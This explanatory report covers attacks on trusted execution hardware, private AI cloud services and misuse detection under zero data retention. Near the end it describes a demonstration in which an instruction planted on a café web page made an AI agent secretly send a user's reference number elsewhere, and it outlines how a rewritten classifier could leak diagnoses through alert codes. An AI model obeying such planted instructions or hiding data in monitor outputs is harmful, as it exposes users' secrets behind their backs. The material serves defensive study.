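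Mior, published in November 2026, is an attack on the start-up of newer AMD chips. During start-up, the security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers diverted some of the processor's writes to a graphics card, so the start-up checks passed although part of the real table was blank. According to the researchers' own summary, XCA's *Mior* (2026), an attacker can then read and modify protected memory or forge valid reports. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and a device such as a graphics card, which AI servers normally have.

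The researchers tested Mior on a single EPYC 9135, where it turned on debugging for a protected machine in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They consider the two previous generations potentially affected but had no setup to test them. Mior worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. It is a separate attack from Fabricked, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it.

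Skyfall, an attack that a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, reads data left in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of that machine's saved state stays in the cache. According to the researchers' site, *SKYFALL*, the processor looks up cached data with a short code derived from the address, and different addresses can share a code. An attacker can use a shared code to read data that the processor should withhold. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although it had altered the test machine to pause while the processor was holding the key. The team says a real attacker could use another technique to catch the right moment.

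AMD dates its low-level fixes for both attacks to 12 August, three months before publication. But it planned to send server makers the complete firmware packages for Skyfall only in November, and those for Mior in December. Server makers then have to release their own updates for cloud companies to install.

### Reading secrets and forging reports

The table separates the two kinds of harm that the researchers demonstrated.

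| Attack | Access | Secrets read | Reports forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Device, DDR4 memory | SGX enclave memory | SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Device, DDR5 memory | Keys from SGX enclaves and an SEV-SNP machine | SGX and TDX, with a stolen key |
| DDRop | Device, DDR5 memory | Memory of a TDX machine | TDX, with an overwritten measurement |
| StackWarp | Software | Private key from an SEV-SNP machine | None reported |
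| Fabricked | Software | Memory of an SEV-SNP machine | SEV-SNP |
| Milan extraction | Software | The chip's root secret | SEV-SNP, with keys made from the secret |
| Mior | Software | Memory of an SEV-SNP machine | SEV-SNP, with a copied measurement |
| Skyfall | Software | Register contents and a disk key from an SEV-SNP machine | None reported |

An attacker who reads one machine's memory gets the notes and weights that pass through that machine, and has to break into more machines or stay longer to get more. The breach is serious, particularly if the attacker takes the weights. But the machine's attestation report can still be accurate, because the approved model wrote the letters even while the attacker was reading the memory.

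An attacker who can forge reports does not need to attack the well-guarded servers. Suppose a cloud employee buys a second-hand Intel server, takes it home and extracts its signing key as Chuang and colleagues did. The employee can then use the key on any computer, including one without a TEE, to sign a report that names the approved software. The hospital's checking software accepts the report because it has a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right measurement, and then sends the hospital's notes. The developer's key broker accepts the same evidence and releases the key to the weights. One stolen key therefore exposes the data of everyone whose software would accept that chip.

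The GPU's own report doesn't prevent this, because only the measured software on the CPU ties the GPU to the hospital's virtual machine. If the CPU report is forged, no trustworthy software is checking that link. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's check.

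Forged reports also undermine transparency and provenance, which an attacker who can only read protected data leaves intact. A report could state the hash of the model that the auditor tested in March while a cheaper model writes the letters. If a developer used attestation to record its training, a forged report could list training data that the developer never used. A report signed with a stolen key looks like any other, so if the theft is discovered in December, the hospital can't tell which of that chip's reports since June were genuine.

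Stealing a key is more powerful than altering a measurement, although both would deceive the hospital equally well on a given day. With Mior, the attacker copies a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, and a genuine AMD processor then signs a report containing it. The attacker has to keep a compromised AMD server running to produce these reports, and a firmware fix can end the attack. A stolen key needs no particular server and works until verifiers stop accepting it.

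### The dispute over physical access

AMD set the limits of SEV-SNP's protection long before these attacks. Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for the company in 2021, said it should stop a hypervisor from reading or altering a customer's data. It should also stop "offline" physical attacks, such as removing memory modules to read what remains in them, but not advanced physical attacks on a running machine. On this view, the chip keeps out remote administrators, and locks, cameras and guards keep people away from the machine.

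This is a reasonable division for a large cloud company, where many employees can reach a server over the network but few have physical access to one. DDRop requires both physical access and administrative control, so a company can make the attack much harder for any one employee by giving them to different people.

Critics object that the operator has physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point out that hardware makers assume customers trust the operator with physical security, while many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Their clearest examples come from blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation report can join from anywhere. Secret, a private-transaction network with a market value of about $57 million, kept one master key in the enclaves of all its participants. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key by extracting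 a key from a single enclave.

The three recent devices cost from under $50 to under $1,000, which mostly undermines the argument by defenders of such networks that physical attacks need laboratory conditions and expensive equipment. Excluding physical attacks from a TEE's threat model is also hard to reconcile with leasing a model to a borrower who keeps the server, because physical attacks are then the main threat.

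For the hospital, the makers' position is more defensible, provided the servers are in a guarded data centre. The hospital has to trust the cloud company about that, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. If the company is honest about its data centres, the hospital is protected against a dishonest administrator, but it has much less protection if the company itself decides to cheat.

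AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the company's security processor as outside the threat model, but lists additional protections against it, released in December 2025. AMD may therefore provide firmware updates even for attacks outside its threat model, where such updates can help. Changing how a chip encrypts memory, however, would require new hardware.

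The dispute is also no excuse for the failures that involve only software. The Mior researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, point out that AMD explicitly distrusts the BIOS, so an attacker who modifies it is within AMD's own threat model. AMD rated StackWarp's severity at 4.6 out of 10 and Fabricked's at 5.9, and described both as requiring administrator privileges. That requirement normally lowers a severity score, but it is a poor reason for a lower score in confidential computing, because the customer wants to keep the administrator out.

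### Proving where a machine is and who owns it

If chips can't resist an attacker with physical access, a verifier can at least ask for evidence that the chip is in a secure location. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines a TEE's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, in effect confirming that the machine is in its data centre. An attacker could try to combine a genuine TPM report from a guarded server with a TEE report from a machine at home. To prevent this, the verifier accepts the two reports only if the start-up measurements that appear in both match.

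The prototype ran on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. It can't be used directly on the hospital's AMD server, because SEV-SNP has no registers that software can extend after launch, so its report has too little to compare with the TPM's. The approach is also slower than an ordinary check: Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. Sakurai also objects that TPMs have their own weaknesses.

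This defence requires the verifier to trust the cloud provider as well. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument is plausible but depends on the chance of getting caught, and DDRop showed that an attacker can restore a machine's memory so that the victim sees nothing wrong. The proof is most useful where the operator and the cloud provider are different companies. If a small startup sold the letter-writing service and rented its servers from Google, the hospital could learn that the startup's employees had no physical access to the servers. In the original example, the cloud company runs the service itself, so its own certificate can't protect the hospital from it.

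Endorsements by the owner do a similar job without a TPM. Three versions exist:

- AMD can issue a signing key that identifies a particular cloud provider, which the chip uses in place of its own. The scheme is meant for cloud providers and works only with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin note that the chip's own key protects the delivery of this one, so its security has the same foundation.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for a machine's identifier. Intel distributes the feature with its attestation software, and it covers only Intel's chips.
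- Sakurai's TEE Anchor, in which the owner signs the chip's identifier, works with both makers' chips and with a design from Arm. It uses the identifier because signing keys change with every firmware update, which would force the owner to issue new certificates each time.

The owner's certificate protects even against a stolen signing key. The maker's certificate ties each signing key to one chip, so if an employee signs a report with a key taken from a server at home, the report can be traced to that server. If the hospital accepts only the 200 chips that its cloud company has endorsed, it will reject the forged report. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter form in which users themselves list the individual processors they accept. They report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

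This defence requires the hospital to trust the owner to guard the endorsed machines, endorse no others and protect its signing key. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines or who tamper with them before delivery. Endorsements also don't protect against Mior or the Milan extraction, because an operator can carry out both in software on an endorsed server in a locked room.

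### Stronger memory protection and revocation

Repairing the memory encryption would remove the cause of the physical attacks without requiring trust in anyone else. The processor would have to vary the ciphertext with every write and store enough information about each block to detect an old copy. Intel's PC chips did much of this, but only for small amounts of memory, and Sakurai says Intel discontinued that design partly because of its performance. AI servers are particularly demanding because a model's weights and working data can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Chuang and colleagues call for more research and expect memory devices to remain a viable means of attack for the foreseeable future. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware.

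Revocation limits the damage after a chip's key is stolen. If AMD or Intel learns that someone has extracted the key, it can add the chip's certificate to its revocation list. This requires no trust in anyone new, but reports of the theft have to reach the maker, and the maker has to act on them. TEE Anchor lets a server's owner withdraw its own endorsement sooner, for example when it sells the server. Checking the owner's list added less than a millisecond in Sakurai's tests, but with this list the hospital depends on the owner to keep it current.

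Neither list helps until someone discovers the theft, and a careful thief will try to avoid discovery. The Intel key that Chuang and colleagues extracted came from a machine with a clean status. Revoking one key also does little when a weakness affects a whole generation of chips, because the attacker can buy another server. A list of accepted chips is more robust because a newly bought chip isn't on it. The hospital would still need to require current firmware to block the software attacks, so the loss of trustworthy version numbers on Milan is a serious problem.

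### Signatures

Every check in this chain, from the maker's root certificate to the owner's endorsement, assumes that nobody can produce a signature without the private key. If that assumption failed for a signature scheme that chips use, an attacker could forge reports without stealing a key or touching a server, and revoking individual keys would not help.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the weaknesses affect any chip's signature scheme. If they do, the chip's maker will have to move its certificates and chips to another scheme, and chips that can sign only with the old one will need replacing.

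## Private AI services in use

Companies already run AI services that depend on trusted hardware, despite the attacks. Apple introduced one for its phones and computers in 2024, Google and Meta have since built their own, and in September 2026 the model developer Cohere began selling one to businesses. All four companies promise that the operator can't read what users send, but outsiders can check more of that promise for some services than for others.

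### Apple's five requirements

An iPhone runs a small language model itself and sends harder requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. These servers originally used only Apple chips, with the same security hardware as the iPhone. Apple's June 2024 technical post introducing the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists five requirements for it.

Stateless computation means that a server uses a person's data only to answer their request, then deletes it and keeps no copy, even in logs. The server also encrypts its disk with random keys that it never stores and replaces at every restart, so any data left there by mistake becomes unreadable after a restart.

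A guarantee is enforceable if it rests on technical limits rather than on staff following a policy. Apple's example is the load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. If it could decrypt traffic, an engineer tracing a fault might accidentally log thousands of requests, so Apple's load balancers don't have the decryption keys. The servers run only code that Apple has signed and can't load additional code while running.

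No privileged access means that even engineers repairing an outage cannot bypass the protections. The servers have no remote command line, no debugging tools and no general-purpose log. Only measurements and log entries that Apple defined and reviewed in advance can leave the servers.

Non-targetability is aimed at an attacker who has taken over a few servers, perhaps by tampering with the hardware. Such an attacker shouldn't be able to steer a chosen person's requests to those servers. Each request therefore travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the sender's internet address, and the load balancer sees nothing that identifies the sender. The device also encrypts each request for only a small set of servers. If an attacker controls one of N servers, and the load balancer picks m of them at random, the attacker can decrypt a given request with probability

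m/N.

If 10 of 1,000 servers can decrypt each request (invented figures), an attacker who controls one server has a 1% chance of being able to decrypt a given request. For a 95% chance, the attacker would need about 260 servers. The protection weakens as a user sends more requests. After 100 requests, there is a 63% chance that the one compromised server can decrypt at least one of them. The attacker wouldn't know who sent it unless the text identified them.

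Apple still has to turn away requests from people who aren't entitled to use the service, so each request carries a single-use credential made with a blind signature. In outline, the device chooses a number m for the credential and multiplies it by rᵉ, where r is random and e belongs to Apple's public key. Apple applies its private key d to the product and returns

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r,

with all calculations modulo a large public number. The device divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, a valid signature on m. Apple never saw m while signing it, so when the credential comes back with a request, Apple can tell that it is genuine but not which device it belongs to.

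The fifth requirement, verifiable transparency, means that outside researchers can check the other four and confirm that the software they examined is the software in use.

### How a device refuses a server

Apple records measurements of all the code on its servers in a public transparency log. When a device needs help with a request, the load balancer offers it a set of servers. The device checks Apple's certificate for the keys in each server's chip and compares the server's attested measurements with the releases in the log. It then encrypts the key to the request separately for each server that passes. A server with unlisted software gets no usable copy of that key, so neither Apple's staff nor an intruder can use that server to read the request.

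The log therefore supplies the reference values, and Apple can't run a special version for one person without listing it there. Apple also publishes the compiled programs, but allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to do so. Until then, devices may trust a release that nobody outside Apple has been able to examine. The log preserves evidence of any abuse during that period but can't prevent it.

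### Outside checks of Apple's system

Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to researchers in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide and the source code of some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. It also announced a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac with only minor changes. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for reporting flaws.

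One researcher used that environment to find a serious flaw in the code that sets up a server as it starts. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrative rights and send the server's operating data to their own machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. Attestation did not reveal the flaw, which was in approved software. Publication let an outsider find it, which is a reasonable argument for Apple's approach.

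Apple also commissions an outside audit, which it updates every quarter. The audit covers how Apple prepares its servers, verifies them over time and protects the information in them. The report for the year to April 2026 found these controls effective. The report gives no assurance about the AI services themselves, and the period it covers ended before Apple began using Google's data centres.

The main objection to the original system is that Apple alone vouches for it. Apple designs the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and issues the certificates. *OpenPcc*, the paper behind the open-source prototype, argues that this leaves users with no independent check against a flaw or a corrupt insider at Apple. *OpenPcc* also points out that Apple has published only part of its source code and build process, so researchers can't reproduce the compiled programs. Apple's hardware checks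 partly answer the objection, because several of its teams compare independent records and an outside observer watches. But users still have to trust Apple's chip and certificates.

### The extension to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some requests in Google's data centres. Its newest models use technology from Google's Gemini family, and the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software, run on Nvidia GPUs in those data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the five requirements are unchanged. The servers use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential-computing mode, and Titan, a security chip that Google designs. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) specifies Blackwell GPUs and adds that the two companies built an open-source version of the host software.

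Apple measures both the host and the confidential virtual machine, starting from the firmware, and applies the same transparency and staff-access rules to them. This is a sensible response to attacks in which a malicious host defeats the chip's isolation, because the host software would have to be publicly recorded. Inside the virtual machines, a separate process first handles each request's incoming network data, and another confidential virtual machine, which receives no outside input, holds the keys that the chips have attested.

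Two further measures deal with forged reports. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that an attacker could use to extract user data, the attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If someone stole a signing key from a second-hand Intel server, that server wouldn't be in the ledger, and the thief would also need to defeat a second company's chip. The Google servers look better protected against forged reports than Apple's own, which rely on one company.

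The ledger gives less protection against an attack on a server it lists. DDRop read the memory of a TDX virtual machine without a forged report, and Google physically controls the machines. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes a systems architect who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. Google couldn't comply simply by installing altered software, because Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. A physical attack on a few servers seems possible in principle, but non-targetability should make it hard to get a particular person's requests that way.

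Apple said it would add the service's full protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users had less protection than the description suggests. It promised researchers the compiled programs, tools and access to live servers in a research mode, with an updated security guide and details of the research programme "later this year". InfoQ reported in July that both documents were still to come. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from an automated tracker of company policies, shows that Apple edited the guide on 7 July and again in August. The July edit set out eight design principles, but the tracker's summary doesn't mention Google Cloud. The tracker rates the August edit as minor. The 2024 guide and research tools for Apple's own servers have long been available, but there is no good evidence that the equivalents for Google's servers have been released.

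### Google's Private AI Compute

Google released Private AI Compute, a system for its own users, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes doing most of the work in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in a platform that Google says gives protection comparable to a typical TEE. As in Apple's system, outside relays hide users' internet addresses and anonymous tokens replace their identities.

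The two systems differ most in what checks the attestation report. An iPhone compares the server's measurements with a public list, whereas a phone using Google's system relies on Google's infrastructure to check them. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group for Google, describes how this works. The phone encrypts its data with a public key built into its software. A Google key store holds the matching private key and decrypts data for a server only if the server presents a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that manages all the tasks on Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation against Google's internal reference values.

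NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review that took ten consultants 100 person-days. They found that, under certain conditions, someone who observed the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to identify a user. Google replied that the large number of users makes this hard in practice. The consultants also found ways to overload parts of the system and a weakness in the protocol that sets up the encrypted connection. NCC Group rated the risks low. The review did not cover the AMD platform, the kind of technology that Fabricked and Mior later broke.

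The reviewers concluded that users are well protected against a rogue administrator, and that data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable because whoever builds the chip that processes plaintext could always add a way to extract it. That argument justifies trusting the chip's maker, but not the rest of the design. Apple's devices won't use an altered server unless it appears in a public log, whereas Borg Prime could issue a false token without leaving any trace visible to outsiders.

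Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before using them, but not the programs themselves, so outsiders can see that something changed but not what. Google said in 2025 that future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence, but *OpenPcc* still lists Google's programs as unavailable. In September 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported plans for a memory on the servers that works across a person's devices. The 2025 description said the system discards user data at the end of a session. A lasting memory must keep data between sessions, so its privacy will depend on who holds the keys to that data.

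### Meta, Cohere and an open design

Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp and uses it for Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta's assistant. Private Processing also relies on TEEs to keep Meta from reading messages, although Sardar and colleagues consider its attested connection vulnerable to relay attacks.

Of these services, Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted comes closest to what the hospital needs. It launched on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge to customers of the standard version (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Each customer gets a dedicated deployment. This makes checking easier, but it loses the protection Apple gets from mixing everyone's requests, because an attacker who wants the hospital's notes knows which servers to attack.

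Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere planned to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere now says its system image, serving program and container rules are open source and reproducibly built, which would go further than Apple.

*OpenPcc* tries to offer the same protections to anyone who can rent standard hardware. Its prototype runs on Intel and Nvidia chips, so the companies that vouch for the hardware are separate from the one that runs the service. A gateway stores and reuses signed attestation results to avoid repeating the full check for every request. The paper grades its own design and six others on seven properties, and gives its own design full marks on all seven. These grades need some care because the table credits Google with separating the operator from the root of trust, while the text criticises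 Google for combining them.

| Service | Hardware | What is public | Who checks the report | When | Does the user learn which model ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own servers | Apple | Compiled programs, some source code | The user's device | Before it encrypts a request for a server | The request specifies a model, but no link to an outside test |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel, Nvidia, Google | Host software open source; compiled programs promised | The user's device | As above | As above |
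| Google Private AI Compute | AMD, Google | Hashes of server programs | Google's internal systems | When a server obtains its time-limited credentials | No outside proof |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | AMD or Intel, Nvidia | Source code, according to Cohere | Customer's proxy, with Nvidia or Intel | Before each session; certificate with every answer | The software is identified, the weights not separately |
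| *OpenPcc* prototype | Intel, Nvidia | Source code | An outside verifier, then the user's program | Once per session, with stored results | Not among its seven properties |

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed a different scale in June 2026. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports four levels. Level 0 relies mostly on policy, and level 1 has isolated servers with a measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds anonymity, non-targetability and transparency that outsiders can verify. Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. Apple drew up the scale and its own service sits at the top, so the ranking isn't neutral. The scale still helps show that anonymity and transparency are separate achievements, since Google's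 service offers much anonymity but little transparency.

### The large model APIs

Most businesses use large models through an API, where this kind of evidence is scarcer. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey, found no TEE-protected inference in the APIs of Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, though both companies sell TEEs as separate infrastructure. It also examined documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, which doesn't describe confidential inference. The survey estimates that attested inference is two to three years from full use and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology already exists.

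The survey's copies of the documentation date from 22 May 2026, and there have been changes since. In June, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced an expansion of Google Cloud's confidential computing. According to InfoQ, it includes a preview of virtual machines with smaller confidential Blackwell GPUs, and open-source tools that encrypt a prompt all the way to a TEE. A customer can use these to build a private service around a model whose weights it has, but they don't make a call to Gemini through Vertex AI verifiable. Cohere's September launch is a clearer exception to the general pattern, but Cohere was not one of the survey's four vendors.

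The survey also left out Microsoft's Azure, on the grounds that it mainly resells OpenAI's models with Microsoft's own controls. That reason is weak here, because attestation is a control that a cloud company could add to someone else's model. The finding therefore covers four important vendors but not the whole market.

### Which model answered

Even the services with the best evidence of privacy provide much less evidence about the model they run. Apple protects model files against alteration in the same way as code, so a server shouldn't be able to load a file that Apple hasn't approved. But the research environment comes with demonstration models, so researchers can use it to study how the software handles a prompt but not to test the model that answers the public. Users must also rely on Apple's statement that the public model derives partly from Google's technology.

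In Google's service, separate servers filter each answer for breaches of Google's policies and for copyrighted text. The answer a user sees therefore depends on both the model and the filter, and the user can't learn from the published hashes how either of them behaves.

Cohere's certificate comes closest to identifying a configuration. It covers the firmware, the kernel, the serving program and the policy that the checker applied. Cohere's list of reported details has no separate entry for the weights. The hospital could ask Cohere to build the hash from the auditor's March report into the serving program. Without that hash, the hospital could show that nobody at the cloud company read a patient's notes, but not that the model the auditor tested wrote the letter.

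## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read prompts

A service that hides the hospital's notes from the cloud company also hides the prompts of people who want help with a crime. Suppose someone steals a doctor's password and uses the hospital's account to plan an attack on a company's network. The provider would normally investigate by reading the conversations, but it can't if its staff have no access to prompts. If it keeps prompts in case staff need them, it can't promise the hospital that patients' notes will stay secret.

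A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" or "cyberattack", can examine each request as it arrives, and the service can then discard the text. But some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. A network administrator might have good reasons to ask either question. To connect the two, a system has to keep some record of the first conversation until it examines the second. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold that record.

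### Anthropic's retention rule and OpenAI's alternative

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts and answers for its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable families, for at least 30 days. The rule also applied to organisations that had previously used zero data retention. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it adds that the theft of customers' login details is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal traffic. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic correctly predicted that customers would dislike the policy, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

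By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related conversations. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text with OpenAI, for instance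 to appeal. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review because US law requires it to report such material.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet check OpenAI's central claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saw the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic as one about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the evidence with the customer.

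### What the companies have released since

The two positions are now much closer, mainly because Anthropic changed its position. On 23 November it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which still requires 30 days of retention but lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes.

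When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the harm category, the case status and the IDs of the flagged conversations. The customer's security team reviews those conversations and reports back, while Anthropic sees only the metadata, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that customers control the keys but can't directly read the stored safety records. The protection also doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files or the results of batch jobs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary exemption, which Anthropic can withdraw, for eligible customers.

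OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), and published a white paper on it that month. OpenAI now documents several arrangements that differ considerably in who can read the text.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who at the provider may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos and Fable | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
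| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | Nobody |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Nobody, apart from the exception for images |
| OpenAI's "Private Retention" | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it, with the same exception for images |
| OpenAI's "Safety Retention" | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI's reviewers |

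OpenAI can end zero retention for a particular customer and model with advance written notice. It can move a customer to Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A hospital that chose OpenAI to avoid Anthropic's rule could therefore end up under a similar one.

These arrangements govern stored text, but the provider's servers can still hold the prompt in readable form while the model answers it. OpenAI is developing a separate product, Private Inference, that uses confidential computing to address this. On 25 November, it announced a test with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the prompts go to attested environments whose security outsiders can verify.

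### A classifier inside the protected environment

If the provider can't read a prompt even during processing, the classifier has to run where the prompt is readable. A design that combines the two would work as follows:

1. The provider includes the classifier's hash in the measured software, so the hospital's attestation check covers the classifier too.
2. The classifier examines the note, the letter and earlier conversations. Those conversations are in encrypted storage, and a key broker releases their key only to the approved software.
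3. Code at the boundary lets out only messages from a fixed list, such as a category and a severity level.
4. The provider acts on the message, for example by contacting the customer or suspending the account.

The third step is the hardest to get right because a confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict what its own software sends over the network or writes to disk. Someone has to examine the code and confirm that data can't leave by any other route.

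Even permitted messages can add up. If each review ends in one of k possible messages, then n reviews can reveal at most

n × log₂ k

bits of information. With eight categories and four severity levels (invented figures), k is 32 and each message carries up to 5 bits. Reviews of the hospital's 300 letters a day could reveal up to 1,500 bits, enough for about 190 characters of text. An honest classifier would reveal far less, because almost every message would be the same. But someone who secretly rewrote the classifier could use the 32 messages as codes for 32 diagnoses. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* notes that OpenAI's system limits the signal from each review, but that the total disclosed over repeated reviews remains an open problem.

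### CORDE's record of every disclosure

The same paper, by researchers at the company Acompany, proposes CORDE, a system that shows users exactly what leaves the protected environment. Under its "confine or declare" rule, data derived from a user's prompts stays inside unless the system first records the disclosure.

CORDE runs two services in separate TEEs. The inference service runs the model, and the ledger service keeps the log. Before the inference service sends anything to the provider or an outside website, it gives the ledger a declaration with the user's identity, the exact data to be sent, the recipient and the stated reason. It sends the data only after the ledger confirms that it has committed the declaration to the log.

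The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively. When the hospital asks for its records, it sends a nonce, and the ledger signs a reply containing that nonce and the latest number, n. If the hospital receives a validly signed record for every number from 1 to n, nobody has removed one. The provider might still keep two logs and show the hospital the emptier one. To prevent this, the ledger creates a key pair that identifies the log. Before sending any data, the hospital checks that the inference service uses the log with that public key.

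The hospital can read every declaration about its data. The provider can read only the declarations addressed to it, and it sees the same contents in them as the hospital does.

In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. A malicious instruction on the café's web page made the agent send the number to another address. The agent's answer didn't mention this, but the user found the number in the declared request and sent the provider a summary that left it out. The provider then had a second agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE, and its report correctly traced the leak to the web page. The provider learned the cause without learning the number, but only because the model obeyed an instruction to omit it. If the model had included the number, the log would have recorded the mistake but not prevented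 it.

The researchers also ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use mock versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Declarations raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the mock services matched a declaration exactly. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the corresponding requests did not go out.

The tests did not include a misuse classifier. Sending one short message per letter would be less work than the 18 or 19 requests per task in the benchmark, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The security evidence is weaker. An automated checker examined much of the code for undeclared ways for data to leave, but the researchers trust some components without checking them, including the software that runs the model. They also assume that the TEE hardware works, so an attacker who can forge attestation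 reports could defeat the system.

CORDE doesn't limit how much a provider can disclose. A provider could declare an entire conversation and read it. The researchers assume providers will avoid anything users could discover and object to, so the protection depends on somebody reading the log.

### False alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose ten conversations in a million involve serious misuse, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. For every million conversations, it will raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At 300 letters a day, the hospital would trigger about two false alarms a week, perhaps because a letter about an overdose resembles a question about poisons.

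If Anthropic holds the text, one of its reviewers can read the letter and clear the hospital, but a stranger then sees a patient's record. Under OpenAI's system, the hospital has to investigate and decide whether to share the letter in an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had explained little else about false positives. Anthropic's newer system also leaves the review to the customer's staff, who often have the training and clearance for such records. This works well for the stolen password, because the hospital wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the provider can't check the customer's account of what happened.

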